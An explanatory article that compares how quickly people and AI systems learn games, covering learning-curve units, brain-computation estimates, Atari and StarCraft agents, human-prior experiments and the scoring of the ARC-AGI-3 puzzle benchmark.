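# Human and AI sample efficiency in learning games, and what estimates of the brain's computation add to the comparison

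## What is compared, and in what units

Sample efficiency is how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often study it with games, because games have scores and experimenters can count every move. People can pick up an unfamiliar video game in minutes or hours. Whether AI systems learn as quickly is disputed, partly because people count different things.

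Two claims from 2026 about AI sample efficiency measure different things: moves made in a new game, and text read before the game began. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that an OpenAI model had used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that leading language models train on close to a million times more text than a person takes in by adulthood. Both claims can be true, just as a linguist who speaks ten languages may need fewer lessons than a beginner to learn another, despite having studied more overall.

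### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against experience. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needed to memorise longer and longer strings of nonsense syllables. In machine learning, the horizontal axis is usually the number of training examples, and the vertical axis is performance on examples the learner has not yet seen, whereas Ebbinghaus tested people on the material they had practised. A player's score in a game may increase because they have memorised the moves for one level by repeating it, much as in Ebbinghaus's task, or because they have learned how the game works and can do well on levels they have not seen.

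Viering and Loog also define the curve as an average. They train a learner on many random sets of *n* examples, take its expected error on new cases each time, and plot the mean against *n*. A person can learn a game for the first time only once, so the human average has to be taken over different people, who start with different habits and knowledge.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, reduces a learning curve to a single number by fixing a task and a score, then counting the samples *S* that an algorithm needs to reach that score. Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1/*S*, so an algorithm that needs half as many samples is twice as efficient. Dorner prefers this to fixing the number of samples and comparing scores, because twice the score does not necessarily mean twice the skill.

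The number depends heavily on which score one fixes. Take an invented game with a maximum of 100 points, and two invented players, a person and a language model:

| Games played | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 65 | 70 |
| 50 | 70 | 90 |

If the target is 50 points, the person needs 5 games and the model needs 10, so the person is twice as sample-efficient. If the target is 70 points, the person needs 50 games and the model needs 20, so the model is 2.5 times as sample-efficient. No ratio can be calculated for a target of 90 points because the person has not reached that score.

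The unit matters as much as the target. Suppose the person explores a lot and makes 200 moves a game, while the model makes 60. To reach 50 points, the person then needs 1,000 moves and the model 600, so the model is more efficient in moves although it needs more games. If the person takes one second per move and the model five, the person reaches 50 points in about 17 minutes and the model in 50, so the person is faster. If the model also processes 300 tokens per move (a token is the unit of text, often a few characters, that a language model reads or writes), it uses 180,000 tokens. The person has no token count to compare with this unless someone devises a conversion.

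Real learning curves cross too, and Viering and Loog warn that one-number summaries hide the crossings. The popular "area under the curve", for instance, treats every amount of experience as equally likely to be the one that matters. Crossings also mislead people who stop early. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of successive halving, a procedure that trains many learners briefly, drops the weak ones and trains the rest further. The procedure nearly always picked the best learner or the runner-up among learners whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often among those whose curves cross frequently. An experimenter who ends a contest between people and machines after twenty minutes likewise risks favouring a learner that would later be overtaken.

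Changing the unit also changes how algorithms rank. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions with the simulator, but PPO often reached a competitive level in less elapsed time because it can run many copies of the simulator in parallel.

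Atari games give a starker case. Dorner reports that DQN, a game-playing program from 2015, trained on 200 million frames (screen images) per game over 9.5 days, and that its 2019 successor MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours, using tens of specialised chips. That is a hundred times the frames in about a nineteenth of the time. (At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of play. Dorner's text has 38.6 *hours*, which must be a slip.) The two programs did not stop at the same score, so these figures don't show that MuZero was a hundred times less sample-efficient. Dorner also reports that MuZero reached a median of 731% after only 200 million frames, on a scale where 100% is human level. The 20 billion frames are how many its makers were able to generate, not how many MuZero needed to match DQN.

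### Brains, models and FLOP

A common unit for the person's seconds and the model's tokens has to start from what the person and the model physically do. A brain works through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's outgoing fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

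A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. To produce a token, a computer carries out a forward pass. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, sends them through many layers of multiplication and addition with the parameters as multipliers, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. Many models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process any given token. Writers often pair parameters with synapses, as Patel does for the sake of argument, because both set how strongly one unit affects another. The pairing is loose because a synapse acts when a spike arrives, whereas an active parameter is used on every pass.

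The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, points out that "FLOPs" with a small *s* is a count and "FLOPS" with a capital *S* is a rate, and that people mix them up when they compare papers or read chip specifications.

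*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives figures that show how a count of operations (FLOP) relates to a rate (FLOP/s). ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more. Carlsmith also puts the speed of one graphics chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed throughout, the chip would label the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A chip ten times slower would take ten times as long, but the FLOP count would stay the same.

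Comparisons usually express the brain's computation as a rate, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match what a human brain can do, given the right software. This range describes a computer that would be fast enough for the brain's tasks. It is not a measurement of the brain, and it does not assume that neurons perform floating-point operations. It also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data around, either of which can limit a real computer.

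### Three budgets

A player draws on three resources. The first is experience within the game, measured in moves, frames or games. The second is computation while playing, measured as the FLOP that a computer performs (or that we attribute to a brain) between the first move and the last. The third is learning before the game began. For a person, that covers a childhood of handling objects and possibly playing many other games. For a language model, it covers all its training, including pre-training, the first and broadest stage, which consists mostly of predicting text.

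Sample efficiency in a game concerns experience within the game. One measure of it is action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to complete a level or a game. The foundation's design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent player might save, then makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to combine them all into the number of moves. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a move is a command that affects the state of the game, so reasoning steps and calls to outside tools do not count. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among first-time players (the upper of the two middle values when the number of players is even).

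Counting moves makes sense as a measure of data and risk, since a player who makes fewer moves has seen less and risked less, but it doesn't make sense as a measure of compute. Two models that finish a level in 40 moves tie even if one wrote 2,000 tokens and the other wrote 2 million, and a player can often save moves by thinking more before each one. People aren't penalized for thinking time either, even if they stare at the screen for ten minutes before touching a key.

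*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post scoring forecasts about AI, suggests that the fairest comparison is probably how much compute a person and an AI agent each need to reach the same performance. It estimates that a ten-year-old uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a frontier model perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Because the first figure is per second and the second is per token, comparing total compute also requires knowing how long the child played and how many tokens the model processed.

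For the invented players above, the post's figures put the person's 1,000 seconds at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the model's 180,000 tokens at about 7 × 10¹⁶, so the model reached 50 points with roughly a fourteenth of the computation. If the brain is instead at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the person used about a seventh as much computation as the model.

Whatever its result, a FLOP comparison measures computation during play, not sample efficiency. If a model makes ten times as many moves but uses a tenth as many tokens on each, its FLOP total stays the same while its action efficiency falls by a factor of ten. One can extend the comparison to learning before the game, because training also has a total in FLOP (Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) tabulates such totals), though it would then be only fair to count the person's years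 of childhood as well. Even the extended total would not measure how much data was used, because a small model that reads a lot of text can use the same number of FLOP as a large one that reads less.

AI researchers have long argued about how much weight to give prior learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. He reasoned that unlimited prior knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any task in a system that barely generalises. By that standard, a move count alone is an incomplete measure, because it counts only experience within the game and relies on the games being new to keep prior learning from deciding the result.

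Imagined practice blurs the line between experience and computation. Some programs learn a model of a game and then practice inside it. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that attributes much of the gap to unfair comparisons, discusses AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if only 100 of those games had to involve the real rules and the rest could have happened "in its head", the commenter would still want to know about the 40 million. That seems right, but only the 100 games would count as experience within the game, and the other 39,999,900 would count as computation.

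### Where the learning is stored

Players also differ in where they store what they learn from a game. DQN stores it in its parameters, the numbers that the training procedure adjusts after a batch of play to make good moves more likely. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays a puzzle game. It improves through in-context learning, which means using information in its current input, such as the record of its earlier moves and their results.

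Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, showed the difference in small networks that had to sort items into two categories. A freshly initialised network could not use 32 labelled examples given as input; it learned the categories only through many small changes to its parameters. After long, slow training on a wide range of sorting tasks, a network of the same kind could quickly learn tasks it had never seen from the examples in its input alone, with its parameters frozen.

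Russin and colleagues see a parallel in people. A beginner at chess learns how the knight moves from a few examples held in working memory. Developing a feel for complicated positions takes years and is closer to slow change in the synapses. They argue that in both people and networks, quick learning is more flexible than slow learning but doesn't last as long.

A language model that loses its input also loses whatever it learned in context, unless that text is stored outside the model. The software around the model, called its harness, passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. The harness can also save notes and return them later. When a history outgrows the input limit, compaction replaces it with a shorter summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compact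 long histories tripled its score without any change to its parameters. A move count for a language model therefore measures the model and its harness together.

For the same reason, a trained game-player and a language model with a notebook are poorly matched for comparison, even on the same game. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a study of people and language agents over repeated games, excludes agents trained on the game because they adapt in a different way. They optimise for one environment through repeated training, while a language agent starts with broad knowledge and a memory. A network that starts from random parameters brings almost no prior learning to the game and has to make up for that with experience of the game.

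## Experiments with agents that learn games from scratch

The belief that machines learn games slowly comes largely from programs that started with random parameters, the best known of which is DQN. In 2015 it played 49 Atari 2600 games at a level comparable to a professional games tester's, with only the pixels and the score as input. DQN played each game for 39 days, roughly 460 times as long as the tester, who practised each for about two hours. This ratio is only a rough guide to sample efficiency, because DQN and the tester reached different scores.

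The tester's scores are still the usual meaning of "human level" on Atari. Researchers convert a program's score like this:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the tester scores 1, or 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its human figures from the 2015 work. These figures are a low standard for skill. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that human world records average 123,000% on this scale. For studying learning speed, though, the tester's score is more useful than a record because the tester's amount of practice is known.

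### AlphaStar

The largest practice figures come from AlphaStar, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to play StarCraft II. In this strategy game, two players gather resources and command armies in real time. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) announced a first version that had beaten two professionals 5–0. Later that year, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described a version that could play all three of the game's races, saw the map through a movable camera as people do, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

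The later version began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people in the top 22% of players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days in a "league". Some were trained to beat all the other agents, and others to find weaknesses in the leading ones.

| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human games imitated | 971,000 | published |
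| Playing time in those games | about 18.5 years | derived, at 10 minutes a game |
| League play, all 12 agents, 44 days | about 13,300 years | derived |
| League play per agent | about 1,100 years | derived |
| League play per agent, January version, 14 days | up to 200 years | published |

The figure of 13,300 years comes from a footnote in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, though people often quote it as if DeepMind had reported it. Vinyals and colleagues report that each of the 12 training set-ups processed about 50,000 agent steps a second and used all its data twice, which implies 25,000 new steps a second. A step covers about 0.369 seconds of game time. Multiplying 12 × 25,000 × 0.369 by the number of seconds in 44 days gives 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 13,300 years, of game time.

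The estimate fits DeepMind's published figure fairly well. The January agents each used 16 specialised chips and played 200 years of the game in 14 days, or about 0.9 game-years per chip per day. The later agents used 32 chips each, and their estimated total implies about 0.8 game-years per chip per day.

It is less clear which figure to compare with a human career. The 13,300 years include the practice of all 12 agents, whereas a professional's practice time doesn't normally include the hours their opponents spent practicing. But the 1,100 years leave out the opponents' training, without which the leading agents would have had weaker competition. According to the essay, a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the gap is more than a thousandfold with either figure.

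Those years would not have been enough without the human games. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated a version trained with no human data at 149 Elo and the full method at 1,540. In these ratings, a bot that does nothing scores 0. A new strategy in StarCraft may need thousands of correct steps in a row to work, and random exploration almost never finds such a strategy.

DQN's 39 days of play and AlphaStar's millennia were both more than the programs needed. Simulated games are cheap to run, so the developers had little reason to limit practice. AlphaStar was already in the top 0.5% of players after 27 of its 44 days of training, so a large part of its practice went into moving up within that group.

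### Practising inside a learned model

A program that does have to economise can learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and practise in that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that works in a loop:

1. **Act.** The program plays some moves in the real game and stores each screen, the move it made and the reward, which on Atari comes from the score.
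2. **Fit the model.** One network compresses a screen into a list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and a move and predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks until their predictions match the stored play.
3. **Practise inside the model.** Starting from a stored or current state, the program samples several moves, predicts where each would lead and looks further ahead along the promising ones. The real game stays untouched. This search produces a recommended move and an estimate of the reward to come.
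4. **Update the policy.** The policy is the network that proposes moves. Training shifts it towards the moves that the search recommended, and the program goes back to the real game with the improved policy.

Suppose a program loses a life by touching a ghost. Once its model predicts that outcome, the program can reject a thousand routes that run into a ghost without losing another life. It also reanalyzes old play with its newest model and policy, so it can learn better from a real move later in training than when it first made the move.

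The model's errors build up because each prediction starts from the one before. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on real rewards early in training, when the model is still poor, and for the most recent play. They also suspect that a rival program, DreamerV3, may look too far ahead by predicting 15 steps.

DreamerV3 (2023) trains its policy on stretches of imagined play instead of searching before each move. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), got diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model. Counting only Dreamer 4's own moves in the real game gives a sample size of zero, which seems a poor description of how much experience it learned from.

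### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program about as much practice as the human tester had. The program can make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, and each decision is held for four frames. This comes to 400,000 frames per game, or 1.85 hours of play, which is 1/500 of what DQN was given.

EfficientZero V2 reached a normalised mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Wang and colleagues call this "super-human performance", yet the program scored below the tester on 11 of the 26 games. These are some of its best and worst results, along with one near the middle:

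| Game | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,773.5 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503.3 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 7,127.7 | 1,557.7 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 42,054.7 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is high because wins have no upper limit on this scale, while a program that does no better than random play scores 0. Breakout adds 13.8 to the total, but a complete failure on Private Eye lowers the total by only 1 compared with matching the tester. Without the six biggest wins, the mean falls to about 0.93 across the other 20 games.

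Dropping only the best results is unfair to the program, of course. If one also drops the six worst, the remaining 14 games average about 1.3, close to the median. This is roughly the idea behind the interquartile mean, which *JEDI* (2026) and many other recent papers report: it averages only the middle half of the results. If one instead counts every win as exactly 1, so that extra points earn nothing, the average over all 26 games is about 0.66. (The per-game scores that Wang and colleagues print actually give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which don't quite match their published averages. The difference is too small to matter here.)

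On a typical game, EfficientZero V2 learned about as much in two hours as the tester did, but its results varied widely from game to game. It did best at fast arcade games that reward the player every few seconds. On nine games, including Alien, Seaquest and Private Eye, the tester beat every program in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Most of those games have mazes or give rewards only after a long series of correct moves.

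Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, shows why such games are hard. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that the only reward comes for a complete crossing, which a program moving at random will almost never make in the amount of play it is allowed. A world model doesn't help at that stage, because if the recorded play contains no rewards, the model learns to predict none, and practice inside it doesn't reward crossing. People can usually guess that the goal is to cross the road.

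More recent programs have not changed these findings much. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art, and its own program, which does not use search, had a mean of 1.34. DyMoDreamer had a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 0.93 for its method. The best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), from November, scored about 1,200 on Alien and 290 on Amidar, a maze game, compared with the tester's 7,128 and 1,720.

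BBF, a 2023 program, did well in two hours without a world model, reaching a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. It uses a larger network than EfficientZero V2 and trains on each stored move more often. According to *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), BBF also periodically resets parts of its network. Both BBF and EfficientZero V2 use a lot of computation for each real move.

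### Whether imagined play counts as experience

People disagree about whether a program that needs less real experience because it practices inside a model should count as a fast learner. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it should because such practice is the natural way to learn a lot from a few real events, and the brain probably does something similar.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who raised the point about AlphaZero's 40 million games, disagrees. He accepts that such methods are useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but calls them "somewhat off-topic" for comparing people with machines. This is because a person who plays chess in their head, or goes over an embarrassing memory, has mostly stopped paying attention to the world. Mental practice therefore takes the place of new experience in people, whereas a program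 can add as much simulated practice to its experience as the hardware allows.

On simulated robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 examines 32 imagined states before each move. At that rate, 100,000 Atari decisions, or about two hours of play, would come with 3.2 million imagined ones, equivalent to roughly 59 more hours. That is far more than anyone consciously rehearses during a two-hour session, and it excludes the program's repeated passes over old data.

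Another commenter asked whether people might run such simulations unconsciously, at many times real speed. Byrnes replied that he did not find this plausible. They disagreed about how much simulation a brain can run per second of play, but neither offered a measurement. If the commenter is right, EfficientZero V2 and the tester may have learned in broadly similar ways; otherwise, the tester needed far less rehearsal to reach a similar score.

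If only real moves count as experience, EfficientZero V2 was about as sample-efficient as the tester on a typical game, whichever estimate of the brain's computation is right. This does not mean that it also learned with as little computation.

### Removing what people already know

The tester had two hours with each game but already knew about objects, ladders and enemies from a lifetime of experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. They started with a small game in which a robot climbs towards a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about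 4 million inputs on either version.

For the main experiment they built a larger game. The player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the goal. Dubey and colleagues made several versions that looked different but had the same structure and the same shortest solution, and recruited 120 new people online for each:

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
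|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (enemies look like sweets) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues masked together | about 20 | about 40 |

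In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The two single changes that hurt players most removed the very general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what keys and spikes are for mattered less.

With all the cues masked, completion time rose about elevenfold, from under 2 minutes to 20 or more. Players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The people who quit were probably among the slowest, so the true average may be higher.

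To check whether the masked versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven program on similar versions of the small game. It did equally well without meaningful pictures, distinct objects or recognisable platforms. It needed nearly twice as many moves only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

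The experiment shows that familiar cues account for much of people's speed on this game. A commenter on the essay takes the slowdown as a sign that the human learning algorithm resembles ordinary known ones, but a comparison of input counts doesn't support that stronger claim. At the input rate of the small game, 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 inputs. The program needed 4 million, more than 60 times as many, on an easier game.

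Some of the remaining gap must come from knowledge that the masking left in place. Objects still fell down, and the left arrow still moved the character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from this knowledge and how much comes from a better way of learning. Nobody can remove all of an adult's prior knowledge, and there is no direct comparison between people and learning programs on the masked version because the full-sized game was too hard for the programs of 2018.

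Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building the knowledge into a machine

The reverse test gives a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues did this with a program called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Its built-in knowledge is a vocabulary for describing games. A description lists the kinds of object, how each moves, what happens when two kinds touch (for instance, one pushes, destroys or picks up the other), and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, the vocabulary can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

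EMPA has to find out which of these it is playing. It uses Bayes' rule:

p(game description | play so far) ∝ p(play so far | game description) × p(game description)

All descriptions start out equally likely. Each event makes the descriptions that predicted it more likely and the others less likely. If the player's block touches a blue block and the blue block vanishes, the agent rules out descriptions in which blue blocks are walls.

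EMPA also chooses what to learn next, by planning to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable description as a simulator to search for a sequence of moves that leads to its goal, giving credit for progress along the way, such as getting closer to a key.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in the style of Atari. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. They knew only which keys they could use. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so its looks gave nothing away. The measure of learning efficiency was

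(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

In the game *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA learned the game as fast as the median person and finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, which gives an efficiency above 0.005. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished a third. Its efficiency was at most 0.0000032, less than 1/1,500 of EMPA's.

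EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still pressing keys at random. Tsividis and colleagues point out that DDQN was not designed to learn quickly, so its results mainly indicate how much the built-in knowledge helps.

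Several features of the experiment helped EMPA. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret images. The games paused until it chose a move but kept running while people thought, and the measure counts only moves. Most importantly, EMPA's vocabulary is a subset of the language used to write the games. The correct rules were nearly always among those it could express, and it could safely assume that the same contact always had the same effect. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the approach would work where the vocabulary fits the world less well.

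On some games, EMPA needed planning as well as knowledge of possible rules. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, the agent failed badly on games where the player must do several things in the right order to get any reward. Removing parts of the planner also made it fail on some games.

EMPA shows that a known method of inference can learn such games about as fast as people do if it starts with suitable concepts, but this does not prove that people learn by the same method. The best evidence that the two learn alike comes from how they played. Both made short, direct trips to particular objects and touched deadly objects only a few times, and they spent similar shares of their time on helpful and harmful objects. People tended to stick with the first way of winning they found, while EMPA often kept looking for others.

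The result also fits what Dubey and colleagues found. People who saw only coloured blocks still learned most of these games in a few hundred actions. They couldn't rely on the meaning of pictures, but they could still tell objects apart and assume that blocks of the same colour would behave alike, the two things that mattered most in the key-and-door game.

Critics of the "priors" explanation object that EMPA is not a deep-learning system, so its results are weak evidence of what a neural network could do. The objection is fair but limited. Tsividis and colleagues wrote the concepts into EMPA by hand, and they leave open whether a machine could acquire them from experience, as a language model might from text.

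## Language models working out the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether the concepts a language model learned in training are enough for it to work out the rules of a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of the benchmark's 135 puzzle games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models remotely and produce the official scores, and it keeps the last 55 for its annual contest.

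### The games and the people who tried them

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

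The designers tried to limit how much a player's prior knowledge would help. According to the design paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games may rely on simple geometry, rough physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Like the coloured blocks that Dubey and colleagues used, the games' images have no familiar meaning, but players can still tell objects apart and expect similar ones to behave alike.

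To keep players from winning by luck, the designers required that random key presses complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with first levels, and random play completes the first level of one public game once in 355 tries. To avoid repetition, they treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs.

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. According to the paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could try a given game only once, was prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

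That rule is the basis for the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. It does not mean that a typical person finishes the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at the 25 public games, and they add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The results varied a lot from game to game:

| Public game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
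|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |

Players got stuck at different points in different games. In cd82, two players never got past level 2, and most of the others finished the game. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels, but only two completed the last. The designers made the public games easier than the private ones, so the share of people who finished the private games was probably lower than 42%.

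### How the score works

A model's score on a level depends on how its number of moves compares with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline moves / model's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the model needs 20, the score is (10/20)² = 25%. Without the square it would be 50%, which the designers considered too generous. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, here 50 moves, so a completed level is worth at least 4%.

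Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level (and weight) | Baseline moves | Model's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 115% (capped) |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56% |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

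The weighted average is 53%. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, which is 15/21 here, or 71%. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its equation caps the ratio of moves at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%. ARC Prize's announcement of the rule also gives 115% as the maximum, so the equation is probably wrong.

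Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch on 25 March 2026, the baseline was the second-best tester on each level. By the 20 April version of the paper, it was the median tester among those who had completed the level. ARC Prize says it made the change because the old rule gave luck too much influence. In at least one level, players had no way to judge an early choice, and choosing wrong could put the lowest move count out of reach. Because the old baseline was so close to the best possible run, everyone who chose wrong lost points. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% at the same time, and the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. All results from May onwards, including GPT-6 Astra's, use the more lenient median.

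The new cap also lets a model score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. For example, it can earn extra credit on the first five levels of a six-level game and take a quarter more moves than the baseline on the last. ARC Prize's statement that a model with a score of 100% has matched or beaten the baseline on every level was true under the old cap but is now slightly wrong.

In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by Qiksolve, a commenter objected that a test on which an average person scores below 50% can't be a test of general intelligence. Chollet replied that the scoring formula is meant to discount brute force and reward the harder levels, and that it follows a standard measure from robot navigation. His reply is a good defence of counting moves, but it doesn't address the objection about average people. OpenAI later estimated from the published game logs that the average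 tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

A small image-processing network won a preview contest in 2025. It learned by reinforcement which moves would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying a great many moves. Before launch, language models completed all three games that were then public, but only inside harnesses built for the benchmark. Duke University made one of these harnesses and the company Symbolica AI made another. The model in Duke's harness needed about as many moves as people did.

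At launch, ARC Prize tested language models without such help, and they did far worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of six of the 55 games and completing nothing else. Any completed level earns at least 4%, so scores this low mean the models were failing levels rather than completing them slowly.

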